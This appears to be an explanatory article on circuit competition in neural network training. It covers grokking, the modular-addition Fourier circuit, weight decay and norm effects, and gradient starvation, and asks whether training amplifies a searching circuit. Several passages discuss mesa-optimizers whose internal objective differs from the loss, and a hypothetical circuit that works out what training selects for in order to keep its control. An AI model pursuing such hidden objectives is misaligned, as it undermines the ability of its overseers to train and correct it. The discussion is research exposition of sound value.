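# Circuit competition during training and whether gradient descent amplifies an optimizing circuit

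## The question and the terms it needs

During training, a neural network often develops several partial computations, or circuits, that each help it reach the right answer. In circuit competition, training strengthens some of these circuits while others fade. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network that has memorized its training examples starts, much later and quite suddenly, to answer new ones correctly. This happens because a circuit that computes the underlying rule has displaced the stored answers. Some writers on AI safety suspect that a circuit that searches, comparing several options and picking the best, could take over a network in the same way. Others expect such a circuit to remain one of many that contribute to the network's answers.

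### How training changes a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Suppose a classifier with only two weights sorts photographs into cats and dogs using ear pointedness and snout length, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies ear pointedness by one weight to get a score for "cat", and snout length by the other to get a score for "dog". These scores, before conversion to probabilities, are called *logits*. With weights of 3 and 4, a photograph of a dog with ear pointedness 0.5 and snout length 0.75 gets a cat logit of 1.5 and a dog logit of 3. The standard formula for converting logits to probabilities raises *e* to the power of each logit, then divides each result by their total, which gives 18% for cat and 82% for dog.

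The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the output is. For classifiers it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. Here the loss is about 0.20. It would be 0.01 if that probability were 99%, and 2.3 if it were 10%.

*Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight, the training program calculates how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly (this slope is the gradient), then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the loss. For the dog weight, the slope is −0.18 × 0.75, or about −0.137. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises from 4 to about 4.014, and a similar calculation lowers the cat weight from 3 to about 2.991. Both calculations use the 0.18, which is the part of the answer that the network still gets wrong, so the steps get smaller as it shrinks. Real training averages the slopes over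 many examples at a time and repeats this for thousands or millions of steps.

Most training programs add *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If the fraction is one thousandth, a dog weight of 4 loses 0.004 per step. The loss currently pushes that weight up by 0.014 per step, so it still grows. Once the probability of "dog" passes about 95%, the push drops below 0.004 and a weight of 4 starts to shrink. A weight stays large only while the loss keeps pushing it up. The *parameter norm* measures the overall size of a set of weights. It is the square root of the sum of their squares, so weights of 3 and 4 have a norm of 5. If two sets of weights give equally good answers, weight decay favours the one with the smaller norm.

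### Circuits and what they control

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a circuit as a subgraph of a network, consisting of features (properties of the input that the network detects) and the weights that connect them. They traced how curve detectors in an image classifier build on detectors for lines and simpler curves, and how a car detector builds on detectors for wheels and windows. In the two-weight classifier, the path from snout length to the dog logit is a trivial circuit.

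Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and researchers tend to draw their graphs with larger pieces. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the nodes are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each position. An edge joins two nodes when one takes the other's output as input. A circuit is the part of this graph that researchers select for a particular behaviour, so its boundaries depend partly on the behaviour they chose.

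A circuit controls an output to the extent that removing the circuit changes the output. Setting the snout weight to zero lowers the dog logit from 3 to 0, which lowers the probability of "dog" from 82% to 18%. Researchers call this removal ablation. Replacing a component's output with zeros can put a large network into a state it never enters in normal use, and the damage may then have little to do with what the component normally does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes substituting the component's output on a different input from the same task instead, which avoids the problem but requires matched pairs of examples.

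Ablating one circuit at a time can miss circuits that produce the same behaviour, which is a problem for studying competition. Suppose two circuits each add 3 to the dog logit, against a cat logit of 1. If either circuit is removed, the network still answers "dog", at 88% instead of 99%. If both are removed, the probability falls to 27%. Someone who ablated one circuit at a time and looked only at the final answer would conclude that neither did anything. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) calls a circuit necessary if ablating it removes the behaviour, and sufficient if adding it to some minimal network produces the behaviour. By these definitions, each dog circuit is sufficient but neither is necessary.

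*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a researcher who changes an output by intervening on a component has shown that the component can affect the behaviour, but other pathways may still produce the same behaviour without it. Such backup pathways are common enough that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes strict necessity and sufficiency as often hard to achieve. It makes more sense to measure control by how far the logits move, and on how many inputs, than to treat it as something a circuit has or lacks.

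### Search and heuristics

A network that steers a marker through mazes with some red walls could contain two circuits. One performs *search*, which means it generates several routes from the current square, works out the length of each, and outputs the first step of the shortest route that reaches the exit. The other is a *heuristic*, a direct mapping from a feature of the situation to an output, with no comparison of candidates. It outputs "left" whenever there is a red wall ahead. If the exit is to the left of every red wall in the training mazes, both circuits' moves do equally well there, but only the search circuit still works if the walls change colour.

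Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that behaviour during training cannot show whether a model pursues an internal objective or uses a bundle of heuristics that gives the same results. The two may behave very differently in new situations, and telling them apart requires examining the model's internals.

Search comes in degrees, so it is less obvious what to look for. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) defined search as evaluating several candidates and returning the best, and put programs on a continuum by how many candidates they evaluate. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, is at the search end, while a thermostat is at the other because it compares the temperature with a target without evaluating any alternatives. On this view, a program that refined its answer with just five steps of gradient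 descent would hardly count as search, because the answer would come almost entirely from whatever supplied the starting point.

Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, had already drawn a similar line, between processes that try out explicit options and processes that steer along a single path. A heat-seeking missile corrects its course as it flies and probably compares no alternative flights. A chess program has to steer through one real game, and does so by searching through a great many imagined moves. (Demski's name for steering is "control", in the engineer's sense, which is unrelated to how much a circuit controls an output.)

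In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) uses "search" much more broadly, to mean any process that takes in a problem from a fairly wide range and returns a plan that solves it. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store finds a gap in the calendar, then picks a store near the day's other errands, and rarely compares whole plans. Wentworth counts this as search, but Vendrov does not think it is very search-like, since people may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities. When a reader objected that the broad definition would include lookup tables, Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work for only a few problems.

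So two people can agree on everything a network does and still disagree about whether it searches. Wentworth thinks the arguments for learned search depend on the broad sense. The narrow sense is easier to test, because an experimenter can look for candidates and evaluations. An *optimizing circuit* is a circuit that produces its output by search in the narrow sense. Finding one could still be difficult. *Searching for Search* (2022) raises the possibility that a learned search ranges over constraints, such as the threats on a chessboard, and never represents a complete solution.

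### A network that is partly an optimizer

Much of the interest in searching circuits goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally for outputs, plans or policies that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it does not search for anything. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If it produces a network that itself runs a search, the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, and its objective may differ from the loss. For example, if every door in the training mazes is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors might learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until it met a blue door.

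Hubinger and colleagues warned that "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a subagent inside it. A network could therefore contain an optimizing circuit without being a mesa-optimizer in any useful sense. A commenter drew the same distinction under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), the blog version of their paper's second section, arguing that a policy that uses optimization machinery to predict other agents and make plans contains an optimizer but is not necessarily one itself.

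A mix of heuristics and search may well be the normal case. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger guessed that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level, consisted mostly of heuristics with perhaps a little search. The host, Daniel Filan, said that people also spend much of their time on autopilot. Hubinger agreed that searching before every movement would take far too much computation, but thought that people clearly do search sometimes.

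A small searching part could decide what the network does in unfamiliar situations, where the heuristics may give weak or conflicting scores. In familiar situations the heuristics largely determine the output, so the searching part's objective has little visible effect. There are two predictions about what further training does to the searching part.

One is *growing control*. *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, an essay modelled on the grokking experiments, describes a hypothetical network that has memorized a complicated policy and also contains an optimizing circuit that matches the policy in a few easy cases. Using the circuit for those cases makes the network simpler if the circuit and a description of when to use it are together less complex than the memorized behaviour they replace. As the circuit improves, it matches the policy in more cases and takes over those too. A commenter on the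 essay doubted that grokking provides the mechanism, because the experiments that produce it differ materially from the training of large language models.

The other prediction is a *bounded share*, in which search handles the cases that heuristics handle badly and stops spreading when those run out. In the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a coauthor called the balance a question of degree, saying that heuristics do fairly well in a varied environment but adding optimization continues to improve on them. A commenter replied that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks, and suspected that if a network did perform something like a tree search, a larger network with the same training would not.

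In principle, an experimenter could tell the predictions apart by saving copies of a network throughout training and ablating the searching part in each. If that part's control keeps growing, the ablation would affect more outputs in later copies. If its share is bounded, the effect would level off while the heuristics stayed active. The measurement gets harder if the parts depend on each other. A commenter on Vendrov's essay expected networks to learn many heuristics and then use them to search efficiently. If heuristics propose the candidates and search picks among them, removing either one ruins the output, so the shares measured for each add up to more than 100%.

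Behind the two predictions lie three separate questions, and it is easy to take evidence on one of them for evidence on another.

Training dynamics sometimes push competing circuits toward a single winner. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) analyses a gate that sets the relative weight of two subcircuits. Each training step moves the gate in proportion to the difference between the probabilities that the two subcircuits assign to the correct answer, so the better predictor gains weight and the gradient reaching the other shrinks. But *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a small transformer with room for three versions of an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. Training can settle on one version or on a composition of them.

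Grokking provides little evidence about whether search would win the competition between circuits. In the best-studied case, the successful circuit does modular arithmetic with a Fourier transform, which is a direct calculation that doesn't compare candidates. There a rule displaced stored answers, but a heuristic can be a rule too. Hubinger and colleagues expected varied environments to favour search, partly because a short search procedure can replace a complicated policy. Vendrov objected that gradient descent works within a fixed limit on computation, and that search uses computation that a better direct policy could have used.

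*Can a circuit grow stronger without lowering the loss?* Gradient descent changes a weight only according to its effect on the loss, and weight decay shrinks weights that don't help lower it, so a circuit that contributes nothing should weaken. There could be exceptions if the circuit shares weights with a useful one or, in reinforcement learning, where a network's actions generate its training data, if it influences which data the network learns from. *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* describes a similar-sounding case, in which an optimizing circuit works out what training selects for and behaves accordingly to keep its share of control. But that circuit does lower the loss, so gradient descent would strengthen it for the same reason it strengthens any other.

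## Grokking: how a generalizing circuit replaced memorization

In some networks that grokked, researchers have worked out what the generalizing circuit computes and traced it back to its earliest signs in training.

### The founding experiment

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in gaps in arithmetic tables. One table covered division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, and *a* divided by *b* is the number that gives *a* when multiplied by *b*. So 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on a random half of the table and tested it on the other half.

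Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. Someone who stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorize.

The wait depended heavily on how much of the table was in the training set. For another table, which combined rearrangements of five objects, the training set held 25% to 30% of the entries, and in that range removing one more percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40% to 50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy tended to rise together. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the other changes the researchers tried. On a few tables, the network had not generalized by the end of training. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, it had only memorized, even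 when trained on 95% of the entries.

Researchers couldn't tell from accuracy alone whether the rule had appeared suddenly or had been growing for a long time without affecting the test score. To find out, they had to locate the rule inside the network.

### Addition by angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay, for 40,000 steps. It memorized the training pairs early and generalized after around 10,000 steps. They used its weights to reconstruct its method, which treats numbers as positions on a circle.

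The first layer of weights represents each number *a* by the cosine and sine of an angle ω*a*, where ω is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, called the frequency. Counting from 0 to 113 takes the angle round the circle once if *k* = 1, like the hour hand on a clock with 113 hours, and 14 times if *k* = 14.

The middle of the network then adds the two angles. It has only their cosines and sines to work with, but two identities from school trigonometry are enough:

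cos(ω(*a*+*b*)) = cos(ω*a*)cos(ω*b*) − sin(ω*a*)sin(ω*b*)

sin(ω(*a*+*b*)) = sin(ω*a*)cos(ω*b*) + cos(ω*a*)sin(ω*b*)

Wrapping round takes care of itself, because a full turn brings an angle back to where it started.

Finally, the output weights give every possible answer *c* a logit of cos(ω(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which equals cos(ω(*a*+*b*))cos(ω*c*) + sin(ω(*a*+*b*))sin(ω*c*). Since cos(ω*c*) and sin(ω*c*) are fixed numbers for each *c*, the last layer only has to multiply and add. The logit is highest, at 1, when *c* is the correct answer.

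For example, on a clock face (modulo 12, with *k* = 1), each hour is 30°. To add 7 and 8, the method starts with angles of 210° and 240°. Their cosines are −0.87 and −0.5, and their sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The identities give a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 for the sum, which is the point at 90°, or 3 o'clock. The logit for each answer *c* is then 0 × cos(30°*c*) + 1 × sin(30°*c*). It is 1 for 3, 0.87 for both 2 and 4, 0 for 6 and −1 for 9.

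The right answer has the highest logit, but only by 0.13. Adding a second frequency widens this lead. With *k* = 5, each hour is 150°, and the logit is again 1 for the answer 3 but −0.87 for 2 and 4. Adding the two sets of logits gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbours. The closest rivals are now 1 and 5, with a logit of 1 each, so the lead grows from 0.13 to 1.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 alone, almost as much as the right answer, but −0.99 at frequency 35. The frequencies also compete with each other during training, and several of them remain afterward.

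The evidence for this reconstruction is strong. Sums of these cosines account for 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing everything except the five frequencies from the logits cut the loss by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful. Blocking the directions through which the five frequencies reach the logits raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing at random among 113 answers (4.73). Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same method, each using its own set of three or four frequencies.

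### Three phases of training

Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they could look for them in copies of the network saved during training. They used two *progress measures*, quantities that change smoothly as a network develops before its performance suddenly jumps. *Restricted loss* is the loss when the logits keep only the five frequencies, so it falls as the generalizing circuit improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when the logits keep everything except the five frequencies, so it measures how well the network could do on those examples using only memorized answers.

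For the first 1,400 steps, the network memorized its training examples. Excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was fitting the examples without relying on the five frequencies.

Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, a phase that Nanda and colleagues call circuit formation, training loss and test loss both stayed flat. But excluded loss rose, meaning that without the five frequencies, the network now did worse on examples it had previously answered without them. Restricted loss began to fall, and so did the sum of the squared weights. The network was gradually switching from recall to calculation on examples it had already memorized.

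Test loss finally dropped between steps 9,400 and 14,000, in a phase called cleanup. The generalizing circuit fits the training data with smaller weights than the memorizing circuit, so weight decay removed what was left of the memorizing circuit. Until then, the memorized answers had added noise to the logits for unseen pairs. Deleting everything but the five frequencies improved the accuracy of copies of the network saved before the end of cleanup, which suggests that the network could calculate the answers well before its test score improved.

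These measurements are evidence against Beren Millidge's earlier suggestion that grokking is a random walk among weights that fit the training examples, continuing until it happens to reach a set that generalizes. A circuit found this way should appear abruptly, but this one grew over thousands of steps while the test score stayed flat.

One limit of progress measures, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, is that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when a network would grok. Their two measures also follow only the frequencies the final network uses, so they reveal little about any that started to grow and then lost out.

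The role of weight decay is also less clear beyond this one network. Without it, the same kind of network never grokked, and excluded loss didn't rise, so the generalizing circuit apparently didn't form. Yet the million-step run that made grokking famous used no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues speculate that instabilities in the training algorithm can have an effect similar to that of weight decay. They also got grokking by replacing weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

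### A few neurons take over

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) observed a similar replacement on a different task, sparse parity. The input is a row of 40 numbers, each either 1 or −1. The answer is the product of three of them, and nothing in the input indicates which three. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples five times.

To find the neurons that mattered, the researchers removed those with the smallest incoming weights as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. Early in training, a large share of the neurons had to stay. After the jump in test accuracy, six neurons were enough in three of the runs and eight in the other two. Eight neurons can compute the product if each handles one combination of the three numbers, and six can compute it another way. The researchers suspect that the networks use similar methods. Four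 neurons can also compute the product, but none of the runs produced that circuit, so the networks didn't end up with the smallest circuit that works.

Until shortly before the jump, the weights of these few neurons had about the same average norm as those of the others. Their norm then rose sharply while that of the others slowly decayed, and soon these few neurons could reproduce the whole network's predictions on their own. This looks more abrupt than the growth in the addition network, but average norm is a crude measure. Boaz Barak and colleagues had already used a measure designed for sparse parity to find progress throughout the plateau. Merrill and colleagues think the growth in norm probably caused the takeover, but they didn't test this by intervening on the norm.

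They also found that before grokking, the network was "not exactly memorizing". In a transformer learning modular addition, test accuracy was above chance well before grokking, and it matched the share of test pairs that the network could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result among its training examples. The network had already learned that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*. On division, where the order matters, test accuracy before grokking was near zero. So the full rule for addition replaced a mixture of stored answers and a useful shortcut, which is a little closer to competition with heuristics than the usual description of grokking suggests.

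### What sets the length of the wait

Several studies in 2026 trained hundreds of networks to measure how long grokking takes. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, start from the fact that unopposed weight decay shrinks the parameter norm exponentially. The time to get from the memorizing solution's large weights to the generalizing solution's small ones should then be proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between their norms, divided by the product of the learning rate (the step size) and the weight decay coefficient.

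In ten runs on addition modulo 97, this formula predicted an average wait of 1,251 steps, and the actual average was 1,000. Over 49 runs with seven different moduli, the correlation between predicted and actual waits was 0.91. But the formula uses the norm after grokking, which nobody knows in advance. A version applied at the moment of memorization was off by 35% on average.

The same study varied the weight decay, with ten runs at each setting. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) ran a similar experiment on a transformer of about 12,000 weights learning addition modulo 10. It counted a run as a success if the model got at least 70% of unseen pairs right.

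| Weight decay | Successes, modulo 97 (Truong and colleagues) | Success rate, modulo 10 (Ootani) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% |
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 90% |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 10 of 10 each | – |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 0% |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | – |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – |

Both columns rise and then fall, but a weight decay of 1 works best for one network and prevents the other from learning. Too much weight decay stops a network from building up the large weights that memorization requires, and even higher weight decay stops it from learning anything.

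The failures at weak weight decay are harder to interpret because the runs may have been too short. In the modulo-97 runs, networks with a weight decay of 0.1 took an average of 12,700 steps to grok. The formula implies that a weight decay of 0.01 would take roughly ten times as long, but those runs stopped at 15,000 steps.

The same doubt applies to the largest survey, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026), which trained simple networks without attention on addition and division, using 384 combinations of settings. Of the 356 runs that finished properly, 297 (83%) grokked within 150,000 steps. Nearly all runs with a weight decay of 1 or more grokked, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that memorization is stable below a critical weight decay near 1. But many networks below that value did grok, and the others might have grokked with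 more training.

Estimates of how much weight decay speeds up grokking also differ. Doubling it shortened the time to grok by about 36% in Kataria's networks, but by half in the one-layer transformers of *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), which had 12 runs per setting. The type of network may matter less than this difference suggests. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that the time to grok differed by a factor of only 1.11 between transformers and simpler networks once their training settings matched.

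#### Is the norm itself the cause?

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) first proposed that the parameter norm controls grokking. It reported that training loss is low for any sufficiently large norm, while test loss is low only in a middle range. A network whose norm is too large can therefore fit its training examples perfectly but have high test loss until its weights shrink. Kataria's results are consistent with this explanation. In all 14 runs where Kataria tracked the norm across a substantial delay between memorization and generalization, it was lower at generalization than at memorization, typically by more than half.

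But the norm could fall before grokking without causing it. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, a second paper from the group behind the delay formula, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the norm at a chosen value by rescaling all the weights after every step. Without this constraint, their network grokked when its norm reached about 55. With the norm held at that value, grokking took 4,077 steps. It took 1,492 steps with the norm held 15% lower, 13,426 with it 15% higher, and 27,925 with it 30% higher. Each setting had 16 runs.

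So no particular norm is necessary for grokking, but a high norm makes it much slower. When the norm was held 30% higher, none of the runs had grokked by step 20,000. The researchers say that in an earlier report, which used shorter runs, they had mistakenly concluded that a high norm prevented grokking. Changing the norm once had little effect, because training soon brought it back.

The result is limited because many transformers include layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network and so cancels much of the effect of larger weights. In one such transformer, holding the norm of any one group of weights high at most doubled the wait before grokking. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have seen networks grok while their norm increased. The norm seems to matter mainly where it determines the size of the logits.

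#### Data and model size

More training data usually shortens the delay before generalization, and it had the steepest effect in Kataria's survey. Doubling the share of the table in the training set made grokking about four times as fast. In earlier experiments by Nanda and colleagues, the network didn't grok within 40,000 steps on 10% or 20% of the pairs, grokked on 30% to 50%, and generalized without delay on 60% or more.

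Grokking may depend on how much of the table the network sees rather than on the number of examples. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* describes a test, with only three runs per setting, in which the number of training examples changed but the modulus stayed at 31. The delay before generalization hardly changed, and a prediction based on the number of examples was wrong by a factor of two to four. Ootani's results also suggest this. On a harder sum with four inputs, the tiny transformer failed in all ten runs when it trained on about 8% of the combinations, and succeeded in all five when it trained on 40%. Without the runs at 40%, the failures would have looked like a limit on what such a small network can do.

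In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained transformers of many sizes on modular division, with ten runs for each combination of size and modulus. The smallest failed to learn the task. Slightly larger ones generalized straight away, even though some had enough capacity to store every training answer. Only networks larger than these memorized first and grokked later.

Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorizing and generalizing. They measured how long networks of each size take to generalize on modular division, and how long they take to memorize an equally large set of random answers, which follow no rule. Both times fall as networks get larger, but the time to memorize falls faster. Grokking begins at around the size where memorizing becomes faster than generalizing. Across ten moduli, the predicted and actual sizes at which grokking began had almost the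 same ranking (a rank correlation of 0.988), though grokking typically began in networks about a third smaller than predicted.

They then extended their fitted curves to larger moduli, where the training sets are bigger, and predicted that no network size would grok in every run above a modulus of about 168. This figure was too low, since some sizes still grokked in all ten runs at 173, 181 and 191. At 193, 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried did. On this account, the memorizing circuit gets its early lead by forming faster, but whether it does depends on the network and the data. If the generalizing circuit forms quickly enough, it never has to displace the memorizing one.

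### How often it fails, and whether it lasts

Whether one of Ootani's tiny networks succeeded could also depend on chance differences in rounding. Computers round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Changing the number of processor threads from one to four changes only that order. Ootani trained 300 pairs of networks that were identical except for the number of threads, and in 49 pairs one network succeeded and the other failed. The overall success rate hardly changed, with 74 successes for one thread and 81 for four. Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor changed the outcome for 19 of 100 networks and again left the overall rate almost the same.

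A single run is therefore weak evidence about what makes a network grok. Ootani's early runs suggested that graphics processors suppress grokking, but the effect disappeared in the larger comparison. These networks are an extreme case, however, because they are far smaller than the others, and most improved on the training and test examples at nearly the same time, without a long period of pure memorization. Their first layer also did not arrange the digits in the neat circle that Nanda and colleagues found. Kataria repeated ten of the settings with five random starts each, and the time to grok typically varied by only about 8%, rising to 18% at a setting where networks barely managed to grok.

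*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports grokking on two tasks outside arithmetic. Networks grokked in 12 of 13 runs on SCAN, where they translate simple commands into sequences of actions, and in 15 of 16 runs on Dyck, a task about correctly nested brackets.

The generalizing circuit may not stay dominant. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes "anti-grokking", in which test accuracy falls again if training continues long enough after the network has generalized. The decline began at somewhat different times with different random seeds, but always after generalization. The modulo-97 networks that Truong and colleagues followed for 5,000 steps after grokking showed no sign of this. Less than 0.4% of the output's strength lay outside the generalizing circuit's frequencies, and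 that share didn't grow.

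## How gradient descent divides credit and why early leads can grow

In the networks that grokked, memorization usually developed first and the generalizing circuit caught up later. A very simple model of a network is enough to work out when an early lead grows, when it stays the same and when it hardly matters.

### One error for every circuit

Suppose that a network's output *f* is a weighted sum of what its circuits produce:

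*f* = *w*₁ *C*₁ + *w*₂ *C*₂ + …

Here *C*₁ is the output of the first circuit on a given example, and *w*₁ is that circuit's strength. The remaining error *r* is the target minus *f*. Under squared loss, which is half the average of *r*², the slope of the loss with respect to *w*₁ is minus the average of *r* × *C*₁. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so each strength changes at the rate

d*w*/d*t* = *g*, where *g* is the average of *r* × *C* over the training examples.

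A circuit therefore grows as long as its output tends to point in the same direction as the remaining error, *r*. Every circuit's equation contains the same *r*, no matter which circuit reduced it.

In the simplest case, the target is always 1 and two circuits output 1 on every example. The first starts with a strength of 0.1 and the second with 0.01. The initial error is 0.89, and both strengths get the same gradient. They grow by equal amounts until they add up to 1, at 0.545 and 0.455. The gap between them is still 0.09, but the first circuit is now only about 1.2 times as strong as the second, down from 10 times. If the second circuit had appeared after the first had reached a strength of 1, it would have received no gradient, even though it would have fit the target equally well.

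Under the logarithmic loss described earlier, the remaining error never reaches zero. But once the network gives the correct answer a probability of 99%, a new circuit that supports the same answer gets only a hundredth of the largest possible push.

### When a lead grows

Most circuits pass through several layers, so their strength is closer to a product of weights than to a single weight. Suppose that *w* is the product of *L* separate factors, all equal to *u*. If one factor changes slightly, *w* changes by that amount times the product of the other factors, which is *u*^(*L*−1). Each factor therefore moves at the rate *u*^(*L*−1) × *g*. Adding up the effects of all *L* factors on *w* gives

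d*w*/d*t* = *L* × *u*^(2*L*−2) × *g* = *L* × *w*^(2−2/*L*) × *g*.

With one factor, the circuit's growth rate doesn't depend on its strength. With two, the rate is proportional to the strength, and with three it increases more than proportionally.

The two equally useful circuits always have the same *g*, so their strengths at any moment depend only on their starting strengths. With two factors, both circuits have grown ninefold when the first reaches 0.9. The second is then at 0.09, so the ratio between them is still 10 to 1. With three factors, *w*^(−1/3) changes at the same speed for both circuits. For the first circuit, it falls from 2.154 to 1.036 as the strength rises from 0.1 to 0.9. For the second, the same drop is from 4.642 to 3.523, which corresponds to a strength of only about 0.023, so the ratio has widened to 39 to 1.

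Training stops changing either circuit once their strengths add up to 1:

| Factors in each circuit | Growth rate | First circuit ends at | Second circuit ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *g* | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 2 *w* *g* | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 3 | 3 *w*^(4/3) *g* | 0.977 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 4 *w*^(3/2) *g* | 0.984 | 0.016 |

This growth law comes from work on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, so together they amount to a single matrix. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) splits that matrix into independent patterns and shows that each pattern's strength grows at a rate proportional to that strength raised to the power 2 − 2/*N*, where *N* is the number of layers. Deeper networks therefore tend to settle on a few strong patterns. This tendency helped networks fill in the missing entries of large matrices made up of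 only five or ten patterns. When few entries were available to learn from, networks with three or four layers did much better than networks with two.

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) includes the remaining error in the growth law: a pattern of strength σ grows at the rate σ^(2−2/*N*) × (σ\* − σ), where σ\* is its target. Each pattern in this law has its own target, so a fast one finishes early without affecting the growth of a slow one. Circuits that do the same job share a target, which is harder to analyse. According to *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, it is still unclear whether networks learn patterns one after another when all the patterns influence each other. The two-circuit example shows how a lead can grow, but nobody has proved that circuits in a large transformer behave this way.

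Multiplication also puts circuits with more stages at a disadvantage at the start of training. If every factor is 0.1, a factor in a two-stage circuit gets 10% of *g*, while a factor in a five-stage circuit gets 0.01%. Until all five stages partly work, improving any one of them barely changes the output, so each stage receives very little gradient.

### Gradient starvation

If every dog photograph in a training set shows a collar, a tenth of them also show a leash, and the cat photographs show neither, then either object is enough to identify a dog. But the leash only appears with a collar, which is already enough, so the network learns little about leashes and won't confidently recognize a dog that has only a leash. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proved a result of this kind for simple networks and called the effect *gradient starvation*.

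Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gradient Starvation* that a small change in the data can make a network ignore a feature it would otherwise use. They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, leaving a narrow gap through which a straight line would fit, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training longer, adding weight decay or dropout, or changing the optimizer didn't bring the curved boundary back.

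They define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens with two overlapping features of unequal strength, in a simplified network trained with the logarithmic loss and weight decay. Because the result describes the point where training settles, more training would not help the weaker feature.

Their test on images of handwritten digits shows how much this can reduce accuracy. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The labels were deliberately noisy, so a network using only the shapes could get at most 75% right. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 73.0% for a network that saw only greyscale images. Replacing weight decay with a penalty on large logits raised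 the accuracy of the network trained on colour images to 68.4%. The penalty kept the network from becoming so confident about colour that no error was left to learn from, so it learned the shapes in addition to colour. The researchers used the test images to choose the strength of the penalty, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for how well the method would work in practice.

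Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment closely related to the question of search. A network trains on a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. It could learn to play chess or to follow the arrows, and either would bring the training loss to zero. Following the arrows is much easier to learn. Once the network can do that, no training error remains to push it toward learning chess, even though every page contains the information it would need.

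### Circuits that serve many examples

Starvation favours whichever circuit fits the examples first, but the formula for *g* also favours circuits that are useful often. Because *g* is an average over all examples, a circuit that helps on all 100 examples gets 100 times the push of a circuit that helps on only one. Suppose a network could use one general circuit or 100 stored answers, all with a single factor and a starting strength of zero. The general circuit would end up supplying 99% of every answer.

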